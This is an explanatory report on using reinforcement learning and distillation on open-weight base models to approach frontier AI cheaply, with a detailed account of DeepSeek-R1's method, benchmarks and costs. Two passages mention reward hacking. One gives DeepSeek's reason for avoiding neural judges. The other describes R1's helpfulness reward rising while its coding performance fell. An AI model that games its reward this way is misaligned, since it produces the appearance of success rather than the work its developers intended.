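# Reinforcement learning on open-weight base models as a low-compute route to near-frontier AI

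## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning on open-weight base models lets a developer build a capable AI model without paying for the first and usually largest stage of its training. The developer downloads a model whose trained parameters, or weights, another company has published, then trains it further, mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The method drew wide attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights. Some developers and policy writers now argue that a company or country with a few hundred or a few thousand AI chips can use this method to come close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day.

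Governments have their own reason to consider the argument, because they could lose access to foreign models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of frontier computing power. It also reports that an American export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all users, because the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. Keeping model weights on one's own servers appears to protect against such a shutdown. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted 184 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries. Most of the model projects that disclose a base are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models.

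### From raw text to a reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters after every batch to reduce the errors. At the frontier this takes thousands of chips weeks or months. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not consistently respond to questions with answers. Microsoft AI (2026), describing its MAI-Thinking-1 model, similarly says that the early stages give broad predictive competence and knowledge but leave open how the model should behave, solve long tasks or use computation while answering.

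Continued pretraining, also called mid-training, trains a base model further on a smaller, selected body of text. The result is still a base model, but with different strengths. Microsoft AI used continued pretraining to strengthen science, mathematics and coding before reinforcement learning. A national laboratory might use it for local law, or for a language that the original developer neglected.

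Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into an assistant. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. This dataset is small compared with the data used to train the base model. *Typhoon-S* (Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, 2026) used 340,000 examples to teach a Thai model to follow instructions and call software tools. People can write the answers, but developers often take them from a stronger model, called the teacher. Training on a teacher's outputs is called distillation.

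In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer supplies tasks and a way of checking the results, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs with tests to pass, but doesn't need to supply worked solutions. The model makes several complete attempts at each problem, called rollouts. If two out of eight reach the right answer, the algorithm makes the choices in those two more probable and the choices in the other six less probable. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns to write long chains of intermediate steps and to go back over its work before answering. Developers call the result a reasoning model. This stage needs little outside text but a great deal of computation, because the model generates its own training material. It also depends heavily on the model's earlier training, because if all eight attempts fail, they all get the same mark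 and the algorithm has no basis for making some choices more probable than others.

Post-training is the collective name for SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, write that large-scale reinforcement learning became the centrepiece of post-training with R1. By 2026, they report, developers were training many specialist models and merging them back into one.

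A developer who starts from a downloaded model avoids the compute needed to pretrain it. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) cites 39.3 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 family, 30.84 million of them for the largest model. Drayson further trained an Nvidia model on eight chips. Often the downloaded model has also had some post-training. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes work at the information company Thomson Reuters that began from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which Alibaba had already turned into a reasoning assistant. People loosely call such a model a "base" too, which can obscure how much of the final result came from the earlier post-training rather than the added training.

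The developer still needs tasks, checkers, and staff who know which experiments to run. Most open-weight releases come without the original training data, which makes it harder to repair or extend the first developer's work. Drayson chose Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super partly because Nvidia had disclosed its datasets. Running the finished model also requires hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski note that for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, its developer recommends installations of 64 or more AI chips.

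### Counting the computation

A rule of thumb gives the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run needs:

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

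For example, the base of Drayson's model, Jupiter-N, has 120 billion parameters, but only 12 billion are active for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. Drayson trained it for one pass over about 712 million tokens, so the run needed roughly 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (0.712 × 10⁹), or 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The true figure is lower because Drayson used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

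DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, puts its training text at about 22 tokens per total parameter, which implies nearly 15 trillion tokens. The same compute rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than sixty thousand times the figure for Jupiter-N.

Jupiter-N involved no reinforcement learning, which takes more compute per token than pretraining and which the rule therefore undercounts. The model must generate each rollout before training on it, and generation takes about 2 × active parameters in compute for every token. Developers also discard many rollouts, such as those from problems that the model always or never solves.

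Developers more often report GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so the amount of computation it represents depends on the chip. A B200 does more computation in an hour than the older H100. The amount also depends on the number format and on how much of the hour the chip is idle because data or other chips aren't ready. That idle share can be large in reinforcement learning, when a few long rollouts hold up the rest. A total in GPU-hours is therefore of little use without the type of chip. A total in dollars also depends on the assumed rental price.

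A modest cluster means a few hundred to a few thousand current AI chips under one operator. Woodward and Rogoyski take 100,000 chips, costing three to five billion dollars, as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026; a thousand chips is one per cent of that. A thousand chips is still enough to pretrain a model. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai cite Olmo 3, a fully open model whose makers used 1,024 H100s for several months at a cost of $2.75 million, but it is far smaller than frontier models. Downloading an open-weight base model is attractive because it lets an operator with the same thousand chips start from a much stronger model.

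### Four premises

The case for the low-compute route needs four things to be true together, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else has already paid for the costly stage and published the result | Disclosed figures in which pretraining dwarfs the added training; strong weights under usable licences | Added training that costs as much as the base did; the strongest bases staying private |
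| The added training is cheap | Full accounts that include experiments, staff, data and failed runs | A small final run on top of a large research bill |
| The result is near the frontier | Outside tests across many fields, against the best models of that date and against the unmodified base | Gains on a few benchmarks, or a score that the base had almost reached already |
| The exercise can be repeated as the frontier moves | The same team keeping its distance over several generations | A growing lag, or suppliers that stop publishing |

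Chen and colleagues assert all four, citing a model that they trained with at most 368 B200s and rank close to leading closed models. Grogan goes further and claims that frontier capability no longer requires massive spending on pretraining. The best support for this view is OpenAI's recent models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so eighteen months of progress came from post-training alone. This is good evidence that post-training can advance the frontier, but it does little to show that a small cluster is enough, since SemiAnalysis attributes the gains to a steep increase in computing for reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis also expects pretraining to contribute again, now that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems.

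Much of the dispute over cost comes from two figures that measure different things. Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run of their larger model cost under $450,000 and the whole development effort about $40 million, most of it for research, engineering and experiments that they can use again. The smaller figure is roughly what another run would cost a team that already has a working pipeline, while a country starting from nothing would face a cost closer to the larger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a similar pattern beyond Thomson Reuters: most computing at AI laboratories goes to experiments, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

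A model is near-frontier if it is within some months of the best public models on broad evaluations; a high score on one benchmark is not enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the closed leaders, so a developer who downloads one of these open models may have a near-frontier model before doing any training. Any claim about the benefit of further training must therefore rest on how much the finished model improves on its base model.

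Policy writers who favour adapting open models tend to promise less than the developers do. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the national models of Singapore and Switzerland, recommend adaptation to governments as one option among several. They describe it as a far cheaper way than training from scratch to inherit general abilities and add local knowledge. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) advises middle powers to spend on adapting and deploying open models instead of building national models from scratch, which it says quickly fall behind. It treats the frontier as out of reach. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes sharing the cost of pretraining through an international public-private laboratory, modelled on Airbus, that would pretrain open base models. National laboratories could then, it says, shift up to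 70 per cent of their pretraining money to post-training and other uses.

The doubters mostly accept that adaptation is useful but reject the claim that it keeps a country near the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build "last year's model". Epoch AI thinks laboratories with a tenth of the frontier's computing probably cannot close the gap through efficiency, though it expects distillation to narrow it several-fold. Chatham House considers it significantly better for middle powers to rely on foreign open models than on foreign proprietary ones, but thinks this could still leave them dependent. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow whose views Reed summarises, wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion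 over four years.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the method can be repeated from one generation to the next. Cyron and Jitsev, in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, write that there is as yet no evidence that anyone can adapt an older open generation to match the next one. Chen and colleagues say that their training bridged up to seven months of progress at the leading companies. They add that later generations can start increasingly from their own earlier models, until the original downloaded model hardly matters. If the seven-month gain holds up on broad tests, it supplies part of the missing evidence. The claim about later generations is still a forecast, because Thomson-1.0 is the first. A team that stops adopting new base models must also find another source for whatever better pretraining would have supplied.

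### Three goals under one name

"Sovereign AI" covers at least three aims: broad ability near the frontier, strength in one field such as law or medicine, and command of a national language. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai test general assistance and region-specific skill in separate experiments so that one does not influence the other.

Jupiter-N shows how far the aims can diverge within a single model. Drayson's training raised its score on a Welsh version of ARC-Easy, a school-level science test, from 54 to 72 per cent, a gain of nine correct answers on a fifty-question test. Its score on grade-school mathematics stayed at about 94 per cent, the same as the base model's. That is a creditable result for a project mainly concerned with keeping new training from erasing old skills, but it has almost no bearing on whether Britain can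 match the frontier.

Epoch AI expects much larger compute savings for a developer who wants only specific narrow abilities rather than broad ones. Even a model well behind the frontier can outperform another model on a particular task. CNAS reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a national model that Switzerland trained from scratch, and got better translations of confidential documents from it than from Meta's Llama Scout.

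A cost estimate for one goal is misleading when it is used to support a claim about another. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a fine-tuned national model costs single-digit millions of dollars, but their estimate is for models that serve national languages and priority domains. In the same paper, they judge frontier training to be out of reach for states with little existing capability.

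## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3-Base

DeepSeek published R1's method in January 2025 and its training cost eight months later, which makes R1 the best-documented early test of the low-compute argument. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind the V3 assistant released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning. R1, the version meant for ordinary users, went through a longer sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly on material that R1-Zero had generated.

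DeepSeek revised the paper for peer review, and Nature published it in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The revision described the data in more detail and included the company's first estimate of R1's cost, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

### Questions, prompts and rewards

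DeepSeek's collection of checkable questions had 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check whether they were correct.

The researchers put each question into a fixed template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the final answer between another. They included no worked example or advice on how to reason, because they wanted to see what the training would produce by itself. They also suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model, because people tend to leave out the steps where they check their work or abandon a false start.

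The reward came from two equally weighted rules. The accuracy rule compared a mathematical answer with the known one, or ran a program against a set of tests. The format rule checked that the reasoning was inside its tags. DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network to judge these tasks because, in long training runs, a model tends to exploit the judge's weaknesses and collect rewards without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Outside researchers quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* note that earlier chatbot training rewarded text that people preferred, and that such preferences are subjective, whereas a mathematics answer is right or wrong.

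At each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts. Over 10,400 steps, this comes to about 5.3 million rollouts.

### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses these rewards to update the model. DeepSeek researchers had developed it as a less compute-intensive form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual method at the time. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. The value model is usually about as large as the main model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The reward is also hard to predict partway through a long chain of reasoning, since a later step may overturn an earlier one. GRPO drops the value model and compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same question.

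For a question q, the model produces a group of G rollouts, o₁ to o_G, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training then adjusts the parameters to raise this quantity, averaged over many questions:

J = (1/G) × Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ]

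Here ρᵢ = π_new(oᵢ|q) / π_old(oᵢ|q) is the probability of rollout i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising J therefore makes rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The clip function limits ρᵢ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to raise a good rollout's probability beyond 1 + ε times its old value.

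The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model:

Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ|q) / π_new(oᵢ|q) − log[ π_ref(oᵢ|q) / π_new(oᵢ|q) ] − 1

Dᵢ is zero when the two models give the rollout the same probability and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave it a weight, β, of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from V3-Base over the whole run.

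For example, suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, rollouts 1 and 2 reach the right answer, the other six don't, and all eight follow the format. The format reward can be ignored here because it adds the same amount to all eight, and subtracting the mean cancels it. The accuracy rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

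- Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each incorrect rollout has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

At the first update ρᵢ equals 1 for every rollout, so the clip has no effect. If the model also still matches its reference copy, the penalty exerts no pull. Write gᵢ for the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of rollout i. The update then points along

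(1/8) × [ 1.73(g₁ + g₂) − 0.58(g₃ + g₄ + g₅ + g₆ + g₇ + g₈) ]

Each correct rollout's advantage is three times as large in magnitude as each incorrect one's, because there are three times as many incorrect rollouts and the advantages add up to zero. If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large influence. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero.

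GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout, so it can't single out the steps that mattered in a correct solution. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as sound reasoning. The method relies on millions of rollouts to average out these errors.

DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings, but came close to GRPO after the researchers tuned one of them. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it needs less compute and is more convenient, which helps an operator with few chips.

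### What happened during R1-Zero's training

The researchers tracked the model's progress on AIME 2024, the 30 problems of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Over the course of training, the model's pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 sampled answers to each problem raised the final score to 86.7 per cent, or 26 of the 30 problems.

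Some of that gain reflects how poorly a raw base model performs in an exam. V3, the assistant DeepSeek had already post-trained from the same base, scored 39.2 per cent, roughly half of R1-Zero's score. Reinforcement learning had also contributed to V3's score, because DeepSeek trained V3 on outputs from a model in the R1 series, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

The improvement was greatest on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5, accuracy at the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there. At level 5, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

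R1-Zero's responses also grew steadily longer, until it was writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before an answer, although DeepSeek had set no reward for length. Guo and colleagues think the model adapted this way on its own because longer reasoning leaves room to check a result or try another approach. They counted ten words that suggest reconsidering, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that these appeared five to seven times as often at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent in the early steps and became common only after step 8,000.

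The developers contributed to this by doubling the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both the average length and the accuracy jumped. The surge in the use of "wait" began at about the same point, so it is hard to say how much of it would have occurred under the old limit. Longer answers also contain more words of every kind, which accounts for some of the increase in "wait".

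R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, it scored 46.6 per cent, compared with 58.6 for V3-Base before any reinforcement learning and 86.1 for V3.

### The four stages of R1

To make a usable model, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and began with a small round of supervised fine-tuning, which it calls the cold start. The team gave R1-Zero thousands of questions, sampled several solutions to each, and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote the rest, using these as examples, and people checked the output. DeepSeek chose a first-person style because users found it more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may also lead people to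 trust the model too much, and that its vividness comes largely from DeepSeek's design choices.

The next stage repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model, with one extra reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to follow. In a separate test on a small model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek also set the clipping parameter ε to 10, so a good rollout could become eleven times as probable before the clip took effect. The team found that a tighter limit discarded the learning signal from too many tokens.

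In the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to produce a much larger dataset. It sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. This yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which the team added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, some of them from the data it had used for V3. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on all 800,000 examples, rather than continuing from the weights produced by the earlier reinforcement learning.

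The final stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. Simple rules can't check helpfulness or harmlessness, so it trained a reward model for each, using 66,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness and 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe for harmlessness. It used these models' rewards only in the last 400 steps. When it used them for longer, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, a case of reward hacking.

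Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Test (scores in per cent) | R1-Zero | Cold start | First RL stage | Second SFT | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, contest programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing existing code | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval, obeying instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
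| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended answers | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

On AIME, the whole sequence gained less than two points over R1-Zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, below R1-Zero's 75.8. The later stages mainly made R1 more useful in ordinary work, and for this DeepSeek used resources it already had, including V3's fine-tuning data and V3 itself for editing and judging. A team that starts from a downloaded base model can use a released assistant model for the editing and judging, but must find a substitute for the fine-tuning data.

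### R1 against OpenAI's o1

OpenAI had introduced reasoning models with o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek compared R1 with the o1 version of 17 December 2024, which was about a month older than R1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was difficult to access from mainland China.

R1 and o1 were about level in mathematics and contest programming. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024 to o1's 79.2, and its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was 2029 to o1's 2061. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, R1 scored 49.2 per cent and o1 48.9. R1's score was only seven points above V3's, and DeepSeek explains that it had applied little reinforcement learning to such tasks because their tests run slowly. o1 led by 61.7 to 53.3 on Aider-Polyglot and by 75.7 to 71.5 on GPQA Diamond.

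The largest gap between o1 and R1 was in factual recall. On SimpleQA, a test of short and often obscure factual questions, o1 scored 47.0 per cent and R1 scored 30.1. GPT-4o, which SemiAnalysis identifies as o1's base, scored 38.2 without long reasoning, and V3 scored 24.9. Post-training raised both companies' scores, but R1 still scored below GPT-4o. This suggests that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code does little to make up for facts the base model never learned.

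Memorised test questions could have inflated R1's scores. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is better evidence because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 80 per cent. On 24 January 2025, R1 also shared first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on users' votes between anonymous answers.

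R1 was a near-frontier model by the standard of early 2025. It was weaker in factual knowledge and some engineering tasks, but across the many fields compared, the leading public model was only slightly ahead.

### The bill

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Training R1 took about 80 more hours on the same chips, and creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total is about $294,000. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* uses the same chip and rent to calculate the base model's cost, so the two figures are directly comparable.

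| Work | Chips × hours | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data | not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Added training** | | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| V3-Base: main pretraining | | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3-Base: extension to longer texts | | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| **Base model** | | **2,783,000** | **$5,566,000** |

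The paper lists the number of chips as 64 × 8, meaning 64 machines with eight chips each. Some reports omit the multiplication sign and give 648 chips, but that number would make the total cost about $370,000.

Training the base model took about 19 times as many GPU-hours as everything DeepSeek added to make R1. The cost ratio is the same whatever rental price is assumed, because both totals use the same chip and price. The usual figure for V3, $5.576 million, is $10,000 higher than the base model's cost because it includes 5,000 GPU-hours of V3's own post-training, and R1 started from the model before that step.

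The two R1 runs took less than twelve days on 512 chips, while pretraining V3-Base on the same chips would have taken about seven and a half months. A single R1-Zero rollout, including its share of the updates, used a little over a minute of one chip's time and cost about four cents.

An outside calculation supports the pretraining figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general training-cost formulas to V3's size and data and gets about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate is lower than DeepSeek's, at $2.9 million, because it assumes a lower price for computing. V3 was inexpensive for its size largely because of its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's expert networks for each token. These networks hold about 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, according to Epoch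 AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*.

R1 is strong evidence for one premise of the low-compute argument, that the added training can take little compute relative to pretraining the base model. It is weaker evidence for the premise that someone else will supply the base model, because DeepSeek trained both V3-Base and R1. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in less than two months on a modest cluster of 2,048 H800s, so in 2024 a skilled team with a couple of thousand chips could come near the frontier without downloading a base model.

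### What the totals leave out

Both totals leave out some development costs. The V3 report excludes earlier research and trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. The R1 figure covers only the successful runs and their data. DeepSeek had first tried the method on a model of about 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips.

The team had also tried approaches that failed. It tried rewarding individual steps of a solution, but it could not reliably define or grade a step, and the judging model was open to reward hacking. It also tried tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to explore many continuations before choosing a move. Language has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the team could not train a good enough evaluator to guide the search.

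The published costs also exclude the work of building checkers. DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their test cases. It had an older model write programs to generate tests, then used correct submissions to remove faulty tests and incorrect submissions to find tests that catch mistakes. The costs of training the reward models and paying researchers and annotators are also left out, as are the identity and cost of the R1-series model that had served as V3's teacher before December 2024.

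The bill doesn't list the final fine-tuning run separately either, but any omission would be minor. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. At V3's pretraining rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, that would take about 1,500 to 2,300 GPU-hours and cost less than $5,000.

Research spending is the large unknown in DeepSeek's costs. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for the V3 project that range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. Thomson Reuters is the only developer so far to give both the cost of its whole effort and the cost of its final run, and the first was about ninety times the second. DeepSeek has not published a figure that would allow the same calculation.

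Headlines made the confusion worse. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's own news story, states below its title that DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, but the article explains that this was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. For a developer who downloads V3-Base, $294,000 is a reasonable estimate of the computing cost of repeating R1's final runs with a working recipe.

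### Failures on smaller bases

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on two smaller base models, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they became repetitive but no more accurate. The team saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues conclude that the method depends heavily on the base model's capacity, and advise others to start with a large one.

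Even at 32 billion parameters the method gave much less. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, for more than 10,000 steps with nearly the same settings as R1-Zero. It reached 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, against R1-Zero's 77.9. (The same base did far better after training on R1's outputs.)

What a base model learns in pretraining must matter as well as its size. In another experiment, the team applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. This base was no larger than the 7-billion-parameter model that had failed, yet the result scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek's account of its own success supports this conclusion. V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and could already produce plausible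 solutions for reinforcement learning to select and strengthen. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning does more than select from what the base can already produce.

This limits how much compute a country with a small cluster can save. A 7-billion-parameter base takes much less compute to train and run, but DeepSeek's method failed on general-purpose bases of that size.

### Did the base learn from OpenAI's models?

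After R1's release, the media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If it did, R1's low cost would partly reflect OpenAI's spending, and R1 would be weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning can do.

In response to Nature's referees, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the published supplement, it states that V3-Base's training data consisted only of web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text deliberately added. It concedes that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, and that V3-Base may have indirectly acquired knowledge from those models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* repeats this statement in DeepSeek's own words, without independent confirmation.

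DeepSeek has not released the data, so outsiders cannot check the claim directly. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who peer-reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe was good enough without them.

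The dates also support DeepSeek's case, since it gives V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. Web text could therefore have taught the base model how earlier OpenAI models answered questions, but is unlikely to have taught it how o1 reasoned. DeepSeek also experimented with Qwen2-Math-7B, which it chose because Alibaba had released the model in August 2024, before any o1 output existed. After reinforcement learning, the model scored nearly three times as high on AIME as the instruction-tuned version. Long reasoning can evidently develop without examples from o1, but a model that solves 22 per cent of the problems cannot show how much V3-Base gained from the older OpenAI answers in its training data.

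## The R1 distillations: copying reasoning into smaller models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a 7-billion-parameter model that solved more than half of the AIME 2024 problems, although the company's reinforcement learning had failed on a general-purpose base of that size. The model was one of six that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family on about 800,000 worked examples from R1's training. Distillation takes the least compute of any version of the low-compute route, provided that someone has already built a good teacher model.

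### Six students and one dataset

DeepSeek had already used the 800,000 examples in the third stage of R1's own training. About 395,000 were mathematics problems, 211,000 were coding tasks, and 178,000 covered writing, factual questions and other general work. The mathematics solutions averaged about 6,100 tokens. An intermediate version of R1, rather than the finished model, had written the reasoning.

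Each student model went through the examples two or three times in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. At every position in a solution, training made the teacher's next token more probable. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning afterwards, although it expected that this would raise the scores substantially, because it wanted to show the effect of distillation alone. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these results:

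| Model (starting point) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (Qwen2.5-Math) | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B (Qwen2.5-Math) | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 8B (Llama 3.1) | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 14B (Qwen2.5) | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32B (Qwen2.5) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 70B (Llama 3.3 Instruct) | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
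| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o in mathematics, though it was well behind on graduate-level science and programming. Scores rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters and slowly after that. They also depended on which model was used as the starting point. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse on AIME than a Qwen model less than half its size, but better on the science questions.

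### Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same base

DeepSeek also compared the 32-billion-parameter student with the model it had trained from the same base using R1-Zero's method, to test whether the student needed a teacher.

| Test (scores in per cent) | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
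| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The reinforcement learning run was a fair baseline because it produced a model about as good as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's early reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0 per cent on AIME.

Distillation also took less computation. Reinforcement learning required the model to write more than five million attempts, whereas the distilled model only had to process finished examples. By the rule of thumb for training computation, processing those examples would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations. On H800 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, that is 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours and would cost a few thousand dollars.

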